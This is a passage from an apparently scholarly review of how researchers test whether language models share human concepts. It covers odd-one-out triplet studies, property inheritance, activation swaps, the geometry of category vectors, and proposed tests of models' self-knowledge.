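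Model size and the amount of training data both correlated with how human-like a model's map was, at 0.45 and 0.33. But these features tend to occur together, and when Studdiford and colleagues put these and other features into one regression, neither size nor the amount of training data was a separate predictor. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.13. Wider internal layers and a longer context window also predicted more human-like maps, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.05.

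The effect of instruction tuning has two possible explanations. The training may bring a model's concepts closer to ours, as Studdiford and colleagues suggest, or it may only make the model better at answering the question. A model that often ignores the prompt answers erratically, which produces a poor map of its concepts even if it knows them well. Consistent with the second explanation, the scores correlated at 0.68 with a test of instruction following, almost as strongly as with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning (0.71 and 0.74).

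The evidence on images is also mixed. In the regression, training on images predicted less human-like choices, although the study included few such models. Du and colleagues found that multimodal models matched human choices better, according to Xinhua (2025). The results may differ because Studdiford and colleagues used only names, whereas a multimodal model can be given photographs, as people were.

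### Prompted answers against vectors

In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by measuring both kinds of answer in the same models. They used 2,539 anchored triplets of written words, each judged by at least 17 people, and 32 models with up to about nine billion parameters. To get the vector answer, they took the option with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor at each layer, and reported the best layer. To get the prompted answer, they gave the triplets to the instruction-tuned models as prompts. The table shows, for six of the models, the percentage of triplets on which each matched the majority of people.

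| Model | Vectors before instruction tuning | Vectors after | Prompted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 66 | 80 | 44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78 | 80 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 82 | 82 |
| Gemma2-2B | 77 | 79 | 70 |
| Gemma2-9B | 77 | 82 | 83 |

Instruction tuning changed the vectors greatly in the Qwen models but hardly at all in the Llama models, so each explanation seems to be right for some models. Model size had little effect on the vectors but a large effect on the prompted answers. The two smallest models in the table answered no better than guessing (50 per cent), although a cosine rule applied to their vectors did as well as it did for models many times larger. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that small models may hold more knowledge than prompting reveals. That is plausible, but the rule also accounts for part of the gap, since it makes the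 comparison that the models failed to make. Choosing the best layer on the test items also inflates the vector scores, though probably by only a point or two with this many triplets.

People matched the majority choice 82 per cent of the time on average, so the best models reached "human level". But Linhardt and colleagues scored models against the majority choice instead of individual choices, so a perfect model would get 100 per cent, and 82 per cent is not a noise ceiling like the one for THINGS. The models' vectors also gave little indication of where people disagree, since the relative closeness of the two options correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how strongly people agreed.

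### Static and contextual vectors on THINGS

Xu and colleagues tested whether a large language model's vectors predict the THINGS choices better than static embeddings do. They gave the base version of LLaMA3-70B a list of descriptions, each followed by the word it describes, and then a new description without its word. They then took the vector the model computed just before naming the object. Using descriptions avoids the problem static embeddings have with ambiguous words such as "bat", which names more than one object in THINGS.

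All the choices in the next table were computed from vectors. The last column shows how far each score lies along the range from guessing (33.3 per cent) to the lower estimate of the ceiling.

| Vectors | Agreement with people, per cent | Share of the way to the ceiling, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 43.5 | 30 |
| Sense vectors, one per meaning of a word | 49.7 | 48 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 52.4 | 56 |
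| SPoSE, fitted to human choices | 64.1 | 90 |

LLaMA3-70B beat both static baselines, FastText and the sense vectors. But the sense vectors close about 70 per cent of the gap between FastText and LLaMA3-70B, so much of the model's advantage over FastText may come from separating the meanings of ambiguous words. Comparing the model only with FastText would have made it look much more special than it is.

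The language model's lead was much larger on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Static embeddings have long done poorly on it. The model's similarities correlated with the ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.51 for the sense vectors and 0.46 for FastText. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that static vectors mainly capture association, while the model's vectors come closer to capturing similarity itself.

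LLaMA3-70B did worst on THINGS triplets where people seemed to go by colour or texture. Xu, Peng and colleagues, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, report a similar gap for word concepts. Some of the gap may be a real limit on what a model can learn from text, but some may be due to the photographs participants saw. If the car in the picture is red, a participant may put it with the tomato, and a model given only the word "car" couldn't predict that, however much it knew about cars.

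### Why a model can agree without using the concept

People who are given no criterion often answer by association. *Cat, Rat, Meow* takes its title from a triplet that asked people whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat". Most chose "meow". The vectors of every model without instruction tuning put "rat" closer, which is the better answer if the words are grouped by kind, but the scoring counted it as an error. *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* explains the SPoSE dimensions by proposing that people imagine situations in which they might find or use two objects together, which would also allow for answers by association. A model could therefore agree more with people by relying more on association, which a test of concept knowledge tries to rule out.

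Random triplets also make poor tests of a concept, because often no object is the odd one out by kind. If the objects came from ten equally large categories, all three would belong to different categories in 72 per cent of triplets. Only 27 per cent would have an odd one out by kind, and many of those would be easy congruent items such as abacus, beetle and bison, where word vectors very probably also pick out the abacus. FastText's static vectors matched people's choices on only 43.5 per cent of random triplets, but the triplets they missed aren't necessarily conflict items. Some may have no answer by kind, and people may be divided on others.

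Even when the choices match, the reasons may differ. The abacus is the odd one out because it isn't alive, has no legs, was made in a workshop and is usually found indoors. A solver that used any one of these features would agree with people on this triplet and many others. The SPoSE results show that choices reveal little about the features behind them. The version with 49 dimensions predicted 64.60 per cent of choices and the version with 66 predicted 64.13 per cent, although the larger one separates "plant-related" from "green" and the smaller one mixes them. The larger version's extra data did improve predictions of similarity within categories, so comparisons between similar objects are more informative than random ones. For vision models, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which networks behaved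 alike but had very different representations.

A tester can learn more from such data by running a static baseline on the same triplets and reporting how the two sets of matches overlap. On 1,000 triplets, scores like those of Xu and colleagues would mean about 524 matches for the language model and 435 for FastText. From these totals alone, the number of triplets that only the language model gets right could be anywhere from 89 to 524. Those triplets are the ones to inspect, because if most of them involve ambiguous names, the model's lead is weak evidence about its concepts.

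### Does the same structure appear in other tasks?

If a model's choices reflect a stable store of concepts, other questions about the same objects should produce a similar map. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They compared three sources of human data: features that Dutch-speaking Belgians had listed for each item, anchored triplets judged by Americans, and Americans' ratings of every pair on a seven-point scale. They made a three-dimensional map from each source and measured how much of the variation in one map was explained by another.

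The human maps were very similar despite the differences in task and language. Feature lists and triplets shared 96 per cent of their variation, feature lists and ratings 84 per cent, and triplets and ratings 72 per cent. GPT-3 was less consistent across the same three tasks. Its feature lists and triplets shared 72 per cent, and its pair ratings explained less than half of the variation in either. Its ratings were also the least like people's, explaining only 14 per cent of the variation in the human triplet map, whereas its triplets explained 80 per cent. A tester who used only triplets would have concluded that GPT-3 organized these items much as people do.

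The result depends mostly on the ratings, and GPT-3 may just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. The human figures are also less impressive than they look, because the items fall into two groups that are easy to tell apart, tools and reptiles. With 15 items in each group, the two options in a random anchored triplet belong to different groups 52 per cent of the time. A solver that could only tell tools from reptiles would match people's choices on all of those triplets and half of the rest, or 76 per cent overall, if people always chose by group when they could. The map that Suresh and colleagues fitted to the human triplets predicted new human choices 75 per cent of the time. Close agreement on these items is therefore little evidence of a shared view of differences within a group, such as how a gecko differs from a toad.

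GPT-3 and the FLAN models that Suresh and colleagues also tested are now old, and current models may not share their inconsistency. Xu and colleagues provide some newer evidence of consistency. When the prompt for LLaMA3-70B began with 24 or more examples, the pattern of similarities among THINGS objects hardly depended on which examples were used. The same vectors that predicted odd-one-out choices also sorted 91 per cent of the objects into the right categories. They also predicted people's ratings on scales such as the speed of animals, with a correlation above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and scale. But these answers were computed from vectors, and Xu and colleagues warn that a model doesn't necessarily use such representations when it writes text. A closer repetition of the original study would prompt a current model with all three tasks, using items from more than two groups.

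### Asking for size or for kind

Agreement is easier to interpret when people and models are given the same criterion. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave both the same criterion in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, using 46 round objects (25 artefacts and 21 fruits or vegetables). Both groups include large and small things, so an object's kind doesn't reveal its size. The task was again to choose which of two objects was more similar to a third, the anchor, in either size or kind. A neutral version named no criterion. The models were Gemma 2, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 14 billion.

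With the neutral prompt, the models mostly chose the odd one out by kind. In any study that leaves the criterion open, a model that does this will disagree with people whenever they use a different criterion.

Studdiford and colleagues also tried to change which criterion the model used by altering its internal state, without mentioning the criterion in the prompt. One method took the difference between the model's average internal states on two contrasting sets of examples and added it to the state during a new question. Another copied the state from a prompt with worked examples into one without instructions. A third, tried only on the smallest model, strengthened individual features that a separate program had found. For both criteria, asking the model to use the criterion gave more correct answers than any of these methods. A failed intervention is therefore poor evidence that a model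 can't use a criterion.

Choosing correctly turned out to be different from having a human-like map. The table gives the correlation between each model's map and the human map for the same criterion, after Procrustes alignment. All figures come from prompted answers.

| Model | Kind, neutral prompt | Kind, asked for kind | Size, neutral prompt | Size, asked for size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
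| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

Asking the models to judge by size brought only the largest model's map closer to the human one, and Qwen's moved further away. The maps may exaggerate the mismatch. Size needs only one dimension, but each map had two, so part of the mismatch could come from a second dimension that has little to do with size. The models also saw each triplet in only one order, so position bias may have distorted the maps.

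## Whether the model uses the concept in other tasks and in its own computation

A model can match people's choices under a stated criterion without using the grouping for anything else. One test is to ask the model for inferences that the triplet didn't require, such as whether something true of birds is also true of penguins. Another is to change the model's internal representation of the concept and see whether its answer changes. The comparison of GPT-3's triplets with its ratings was a step towards the first test, but both tasks involved judging similarity, and a concept should also help the model answer questions that aren't about similarity.

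### Do penguins inherit what is true of birds?

If birds have some unfamiliar hormone, penguins probably have it too. Psychologists call this inference property inheritance. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested language models on it with questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that penguins are daxable?" They compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". "Daxable" is an invented word, so no model can have learned from its training text which animals are daxable.

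They took 2,016 pairs of a category and a member from THINGS and built an equal number of false pairs, each matching a category with a nonmember. For each category, half of the nonmembers were the most similar ones available and half were the least similar. One of their two similarity measures used SPoSE vectors, which are derived from human odd-one-out choices. On that measure, bee (0.92) and gazelle (0.87) are closer to "bird" than penguin is (0.82). A solver that extended the property to whatever was most similar would therefore choose the bee over the penguin.

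The four models, which had between two and nine billion parameters, answered 79 to 85 per cent of these pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50. When the premise named one property and the question another, they correctly preferred "no" at least 83 per cent of the time, so their answers didn't depend only on whether the two nouns went together.

The models also gave "yes" a higher average probability for similar pairs than for dissimilar ones, both among members and among outsiders. The average was usually above 50 per cent for members and below it for outsiders, although Llama 3 8B leaned towards "yes" for similar outsiders.

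This influence of similarity doesn't show that the models lack the concept. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 1998 study by the psychologist Steven Sloman, in which people extended properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. Their answers can be reasonable, because "birds fly" is true in general although penguins don't fly, and "birds are daxable" may be the same kind of statement. A tester who wants one right answer should write "all birds are daxable", then ask about each of the three words in the triplet.

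### Copying a judgement from one question to another

Correct inferences don't show how a model reaches them, so Rodriguez and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search to search the models' internal states for the judgement that one thing is a kind of another.

1. Run the model on a source question whose right answer is "yes", such as whether robins are daxable given that birds are. Record its internal state at one layer and one word position.
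2. Run the model on a base question whose right answer is "no", with orchids in place of robins.
3. At the same layer and position, overwrite part of the base state with the matching part of the source state, and leave everything else alone.
4. Let the model finish. If the copied part carries the judgement that the second thing is a kind of the first, the answer should change to "yes".

A program learns which directions in the vector space to copy. Rodriguez and colleagues trained it on 3,000 questions and tested it on the rest, measuring how often the model's answer matched the copied judgement after a swap. Swaps worked best around the last token of the second noun, near layer 10 in Mistral 7B and between layers 10 and 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Swaps at the first noun worked poorly, which makes sense because a model that processes text from left to right can't determine whether robins are birds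 before it reaches "robins".

A program that learns where to intervene might create an effect that the model doesn't normally show. As a control, the researchers had the program learn to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". The scores were always lower with these words, so the main result depends on something already in the model.

They also tested the swaps on pairs where similarity and membership conflict (dissimilar members and similar outsiders). The table gives the results as percentages, with similarity measured by SPoSE.

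| Model | Correct answers without a swap | Successful swaps, all pairs | Successful swaps, conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 83 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 85 | 67 |

The drop was only three to five points with the other measure, which compares vectors for word senses. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of category and similarity are entangled. Some of the drop may come from the models' mistakes. If a model already answers that bees inherit the properties of birds, copying its state from the bee question copies that mistake. But even then, similarity has affected the judgement before the swap.

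### Wings and passengers

Knowing a kind of thing also involves knowing which of its common properties are part of being that kind of thing. Airplanes have wings and carry passengers, but only the wings seem to be part of being an airplane. Some psychologists argue that nobody could learn this distinction from associations, because sentences about both types of property have the same form.

Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) tested that argument in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* with 208 general statements. They had 84 people rate each statement from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). Adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the score of "Airplanes have wings" from 2.9 to 2.6, and lowered the score of the statement about passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. People also rated how common each property is. In the human ratings, differences in how common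 the properties are did not fully explain the distinction.

For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, the cosine similarity between the thing and the property served as the rating. The similarities were higher for properties like wings, but most of the difference disappeared after controlling for how common the property was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the sentences directly. After the same control, GPT-3.5's "because" ratings barely differed between the two kinds of property, while GPT-4's differed clearly.

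GPT-4's success shows that a system trained mainly on text can learn to draw the distinction. The contrast with the older models is harder to interpret, because they were scored by the cosine between phrases such as "airplanes" and "have wings", which leaves out the "because" relation being tested. Part of the improvement may come from asking the question properly. GPT-4 was the newest model tested, so the results don't show how current models do. The design is still useful, because a solver that goes by how often two things occur together should treat a dog's collar much like its bark and miss the distinction.

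### Equal knowledge put to unequal use

A model may know that dogs are mammals but fail to use the fact when a question depends on it. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven language models with versions trained further on images and text. They turned annotated pictures into written descriptions and asked the models about them. A description might mention a dog on a surfboard, and the question would be whether the scene contains any mammals. Each question came with four others that named a wrong category, and a model got credit only for answering all five correctly.

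Six of the seven image-trained models beat their text-only counterparts, although the test contained no images. But when Qin and colleagues asked the models directly whether a cat is a feline, or whether it is a vehicle, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The similarities between categories were also nearly the same in both versions of a model, with a correlation of at least 0.95 in every pair.

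The difference appeared when the models processed words in context. In the Qwen2.5 pair, Qin and colleagues measured how much closer the representation of "dog" in the description was to that of "mammal" in the question than to those of the wrong categories. At most layers, this gap predicted correct answers better in the image-trained version. The evidence is correlational, and the image-trained models had also seen more text. Still, two models with almost the same arrangement of categories can differ in how well they use those categories, so a tester can't infer use from the arrangement alone.

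### The geometry of categories

Other researchers look for concepts in the arrangement itself. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from what a concept's vector ought to do. They work with unembeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. A token's score is the dot product of its unembedding and the model's final internal state, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If we add α times a vector ℓ to that state, the log odds of "sparrow" against "dog" change by

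α ℓ · (g(sparrow) − g(dog))

where g is a word's unembedding after whitening, with ℓ and the state expressed in matching coordinates.

Adding a vector ℓ for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. The relative odds of any two animal words must therefore stay the same, so every animal word has the same dot product with ℓ. This puts the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" at right angles to ℓ, along with the difference between those for "bird" and "animal". With invented numbers, animal could be (2, 0, 0), bird (2, 1, 0) and mammal (2, 0, 1). The vectors for a set of contrasting categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a solid shape.

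Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and measured how far its remaining words extended along that vector. For most noun categories, members scored about 1 and words outside the category scored about 0, as predicted. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words.

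### The same shapes from nonsense

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles and solid shapes are trivial in a space with so many dimensions. The critics ran the original code on emotion words and found "joy" at right angles to "sadness", although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also made up five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, and again got right angles and solid shapes. They got the same result when they replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones.

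A small example shows why. Suppose eight words have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, as whitening tends to make them when there are no more words than dimensions. Suppose also that penguin, hammer, Tuesday and cheese form a made-up category, with penguin and hammer as a subcategory, and that each group's vector is the average of its words' vectors. With the four words' vectors as axes, the category's vector is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the subcategory's is (½, ½, 0, 0). Subtracting the first from the second gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is at right angles to the category's vector, as the theory requires for birds and animals.

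Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so the tokens' vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. But the cosine between two random directions in that space has a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.022, so it is typically within a few hundredths of zero. We should therefore expect near-right angles from almost any grouping.

The critique doesn't explain Park and colleagues' result on held-out words. In the example, a vector built from penguin and hammer can't pick out Tuesday, because Tuesday is at right angles to both. A category whose vector picks out members that weren't used to build it has something that the nonsense group lacks. Distance from the centre may also carry information. A commenter on *The geometry of feelings and nonsense*, an online post making the same criticism, found that random words from Gemma's vocabulary formed similar shapes but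 lay closer to the centre than animal words did. The average of 100 unit vectors at right angles to one another has a length of only 0.1, but if the words share a direction, their average is longer.

### A tree from word counts

Real categories do have structure in these spaces, then, but it may require nothing beyond word statistics. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet's tree tend to occur near each other more often. Their measure of co-occurrence is a close relative of PMI that can't exceed 2. For two words d steps apart in the tree, it falls roughly as

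f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235 d)

In the main example, organisms divide into animals and plants, animals into birds and fish, and plants into flowers and trees. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, which gives a value of 0.166, while "bird" and "flower" are four steps apart, which gives 0.014. Each word has a value of 1.967 with itself.

We can put these values into a table with a row and a column for each of the four lowest words. An eigenvector of the table is a pattern of weights, one per word, that changes only in scale when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, measures how much the word vectors built from the table vary along that pattern.

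| Pattern | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | + | + | + | + | 2.16 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 2.11 |
| Bird against fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1.80 |

The broad division comes before the finer ones, even though the calculation used only distances. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for any full binary tree in which co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. They then sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. The vectors of word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the predicted patterns far better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words. The match in Gemma didn't depend on whitening. Vectors computed from the formula alone also reproduced the angles of nearly 90 degrees between a category and what sets its subcategories apart.

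The theory covers programs like word2vec and leaves out ambiguous words. The same pattern occurs in Gemma, but that doesn't show that the same process produced it. Still, word2vec has the pattern too, so the pattern can't be evidence that Gemma does more with categories than word2vec does.

### Which shuffle to use

Nava and Wyart also paired subcategories with the wrong parent categories, and the right angles disappeared. This result and the critics' finding of right angles everywhere can both be correct, as the eight-word example shows. If we compare the subcategory of penguin and hammer with a category made of the other four words, the cosine in the right-angle test is −0.58 instead of 0. Both groups are nonsense, but the test fails because penguin and hammer aren't among the parent category's words.

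Shuffling parents therefore tests only whether one group contains the other. A better control keeps the tree and the group sizes but fills the groups with random words. If the random groups give the same angles, the angles are not evidence about concepts.

The tester should also estimate a category and its subcategory from separate words. In the example, if we build the category's vector from Tuesday and cheese and the subcategory's from penguin and hammer, the cosine is −0.71 and the nonsense group correctly fails. A real category can still pass, because its words have something in common. Nava and Wyart followed Park and colleagues in choosing 70 per cent of each category's words independently, which removes only some of the overlap.

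Even if a category passes the test with separate words, it may do so only because its words occur in similar contexts. Running the same test on static word vectors indicates how much of the result requires a language model.

### Can an arrangement of vectors be knowledge?

The best case for calling such an arrangement knowledge begins with a point Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that a model trained to predict text has to recognize the same thing under many descriptions to do it well. Their main example is a direction that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and for pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated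 questions, including one about food at McDonald's.

On this view, a direction is a concept of a thing if it responds to that thing in its various forms, responds more strongly to it than to anything else, and affects what the model does. A direction learned from word statistics can still be a concept, because how a representation was learned doesn't settle what it is for. People also learn about birds partly from which features tend to occur together.

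The strongest objection is that a file of word2vec vectors contains a tree of animals and plants but can't answer a question. Someone has to supply a rule for reading answers from the vectors, and the answers may depend heavily on that rule. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about language models in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, noting that a researcher may be able to decode information from a model's states that the model doesn't use when it predicts text. The bridge example doesn't fully answer this objection. Amplifying a strong association with the bridge's name could also make a model keep mentioning the bridge, so the mentions don't show that the model uses the direction when it reasons about bridges.

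It seems best to count an arrangement as knowledge to the extent that the model uses it to answer the questions the concept should help with.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues propose a measure that falls between testing whether a concept is present in a model and testing whether the model uses it. They find the directions that encode the concept and calculate what share of the model's sensitivity lies along them. Sensitivity to a direction is how strongly small changes along it would affect the model's prediction errors. Suppose a concept takes up 10 of 1,000 dimensions. Ten random directions would be expected to account for 1 per cent of the sensitivity, so a share of 8 per cent is eight times the expected amount, or 3 on their base-2 logarithmic scale.

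They then subtract the result for a control in which each word has a random label, since a classifier can score well by memorizing words. In two small models, the difference was positive for most of the 12 concepts they tried, including broad noun categories. The models' predictions are therefore especially sensitive to these directions, but this result doesn't show which questions the directions help to answer.

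### Changing what kind of animal a penguin is

We can test the dispute by contrasting a single fixed similarity with a representation that the model uses differently for different criteria. There is already some evidence against a fixed similarity. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into prompts that drew attention to a word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation and so on. Across 23 models, each prompt moved different words in different directions, and the most important direction accounted for at most 15 per cent of the variation. The distances between words therefore depend on the prompt. They didn't test whether these shifts change the model's answers to suit the criterion.

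An odd-one-out test can do that by combining the two-criterion design with the swap Rodriguez and colleagues used. For example, a tester could ask the model, in separate conversations, which of penguin, sparrow and bat differs in kind and which differs in its ability to fly. The tester would then overwrite the part of the penguin's representation that encodes its kind with the same part from "seal". Seals are mammals, but like penguins they swim, live in cold places and can't fly. If the swap changes only the kind, the sparrow becomes the only bird, while the penguin is still the only animal that can't fly.

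| How the model answers | Kind, before | Kind, after | Flight, before | Flight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the representation by criterion | bat | sparrow | penguin | penguin |
| Uses one fixed similarity | bat | sparrow | bat | sparrow |
| Has the representation but doesn't use it | bat | bat | penguin | penguin |

The second row assumes that the fixed similarity pairs the two birds before the swap and the penguin with the bat afterwards. The tester needs both questions because the one about kind can't distinguish the first two rows, and the one about flight can't distinguish the first from the third.

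The tester should learn the directions for kind from other animals, or the program may simply learn to produce the answer "sparrow". Copying the same part from "ostrich", another bird, should have no effect, and a change of the same size in a random direction should have none either. The tester should also try directions learned from nonsense categories. If those work equally well, the intervention is probably strong enough to produce the result whatever the model knows. Asking the model whether it noticed the change would be a separate test, of its self-knowledge.

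A successful swap is better evidence than a failed one. A swap can fail because the tester chose the wrong layer, or because the model identified the penguin as a bird in several places. Beckmann and Queloz stress that language models often run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel, so disabling one may not change the answer. If the kind answer stays "bat", the tester should try other layers and several positions together before concluding that the model doesn't use the representation.

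## Asking a model about its own choices, traits and texts

A tester can also use odd-one-out questions to ask a model about itself. The tester might ask which of penguin, sparrow and bat the model would choose as the odd one out, or which of three texts it didn't write. The right answer depends on facts about the model, so the test measures self-knowledge, which is accurate information a model has about its own choices, traits or internal states.

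Nobody seems to have published an odd-one-out test of self-knowledge, so the two designs here are proposals based on related studies. The closest published test is in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024). A model wrote questions intended to help it recognize its own answers. Several models, including the one that wrote the questions, answered them without being told their purpose. The question writer then had to pick out its own answer.

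A model can be right about itself using only general knowledge. If nearly everyone picks the bat as the odd one out, a model that predicts it would pick the bat may only know what most people pick. Privileged access requires more, namely self-knowledge that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs could not match. Testing for it means comparing the model's predictions about itself with those of an outside predictor, which can be another model, a person or a fixed rule. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar comparison in 1977 and found that people's accounts of what had influenced them were often no more accurate than strangers' guesses.

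### Recording choices and asking for predictions

In the first design, the tester asks the model for the odd one out in triplets of words without stating a criterion, so that different models can reasonably choose differently. The tester presents each triplet in 24 new conversations, four for each order of the words, and splits these runs into two halves with the same mix of orders. In other conversations, the tester shows the model the same three words and asks which one it would choose if asked for the odd one out. A prediction is right if it matches the model's most frequent choice.

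Unstable choices limit the score a predictor can reach. If the most frequent choices in the two halves agree on 85 per cent of the triplets, even a perfect predictor would score about 85 to 92 per cent.

The tester then compares the self-predictions with those of several outside predictors, each of which tests a different explanation.

| Outside predictor | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The choice most people make | The model knows what people usually answer |
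| The vector baseline | The prediction follows similarities between words |
| Another model trained on the tested model's choices | The choices follow patterns an observer could learn |
| A near-identical model | Models with nearly the same training answer alike |

The trained predictor should learn from triplets whose words don't appear in the test. The near-identical model could be the same model trained from another random starting point or, failing that, the closest version available. The tester asks it the same question about what it would choose and counts its answer as a guess about the tested model. The tester can also ask the tested model which word a capable AI model in general would choose, which takes little extra work.

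Training a model to predict its own choices can change those choices, so a tester must record them again afterwards. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour and found that the models' descriptions of themselves then partly reflected how they had behaved before the training.

The tested model and the outside predictors will probably agree on most triplets, so the tester should keep the ones on which the model and its peers usually choose differently. But some differences arise by chance. Suppose the model and a peer both choose "bat" 60 per cent of the time and "penguin" 40 per cent. If each is run once, they will differ on 48 per cent of such triplets. If the tester keeps those triplets and uses the same runs to score predictions of the model's choice, the model's recorded choice will always be right and the peer's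 always wrong, although the two models behave identically. On fresh runs, either recorded choice would be right half the time. The tester should therefore select triplets using half of the runs and score the predictions on the other half.

This filter also puts the peers at a disadvantage, since it keeps the triplets on which their choices differ from the model's. It is fairer to filter with one group of models, compare with another, and also report the result for the full set.

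### A gain of four points

Suppose that 500 triplets remain, that self-prediction is right on 350 of them (70 per cent), and that the best outside predictor is right on 330 (66 per cent).

| | Outside predictor right | Outside predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction right | 290 | 60 |
| Self-prediction wrong | 40 | 110 |

For the 100 triplets on which exactly one of the two is right, McNemar's test gives

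z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0

This corresponds to p = 0.046, but an exact calculation gives 0.057, so the evidence is borderline. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is about 0.1 to 7.9 points. If the proportions stayed the same, z would reach 3 at about 1,100 triplets. An outside predictor that got 20 more triplets right would erase the gain, so the strength of the result depends on how good the tester's best outside predictor was.

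### When the model silently redoes the task

A model could achieve even a large gain by doing the task silently. The question about its choice contains the triplet, so it can work out the odd one out and report the result as its prediction. This gives it an advantage because no outside predictor runs exactly the same computation. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues call this self-simulation in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) and consider it a very limited kind of introspection.

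Self-simulation arguably meets the definition of privileged access, because an observer who has only the model's inputs and outputs can't do it. But it doesn't require the model to have any information about its habits, just as a person who answers the same question twice will tend to give the same answer even if she knows nothing about her habits.

The tester can make this harder by asking about a tendency without showing a triplet, for example how often the model chooses by kind when kind and size would give different answers. Some evidence suggests that models do badly on such questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an earlier study by Laine and colleagues in which models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow. All of them did only slightly better than chance.

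Asking about answers that are too long to work out in one step also helps. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) had models list five words they associated with a target word, then asked them in a separate session which of several words were on the list. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63 per cent of the time. Ezra and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent for guessing, but most of the words weren't on the lists, so always answering "no" would also have scored above 50 per cent.

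### Evidence for and against privileged access

Comparing a model's self-predictions with another model's predictions of it goes back to Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character, whether the answer would start with a vowel, or whether it would be among certain options. They also trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own answers better than the second model did, which they took as evidence of privileged access.

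Their models couldn't predict the name of a story's main character or the length of an answer. We would expect this if a model predicts itself by silently starting to answer, since the first word is available at once but the rest of the answer isn't.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, so a second model might predict it less well only because the two differ. They tested 21 open models (1.5 to 405 billion parameters) in a way that separates similarity from self-access.

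For pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, they measured each model's preference both directly, as log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), and by asking the model which sentence was better English. They then correlated model A's answers with model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model with itself. Some of the models were near copies of each other, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If A has privileged access to its own preferences, its answers should match those preferences better than they match a near copy's.

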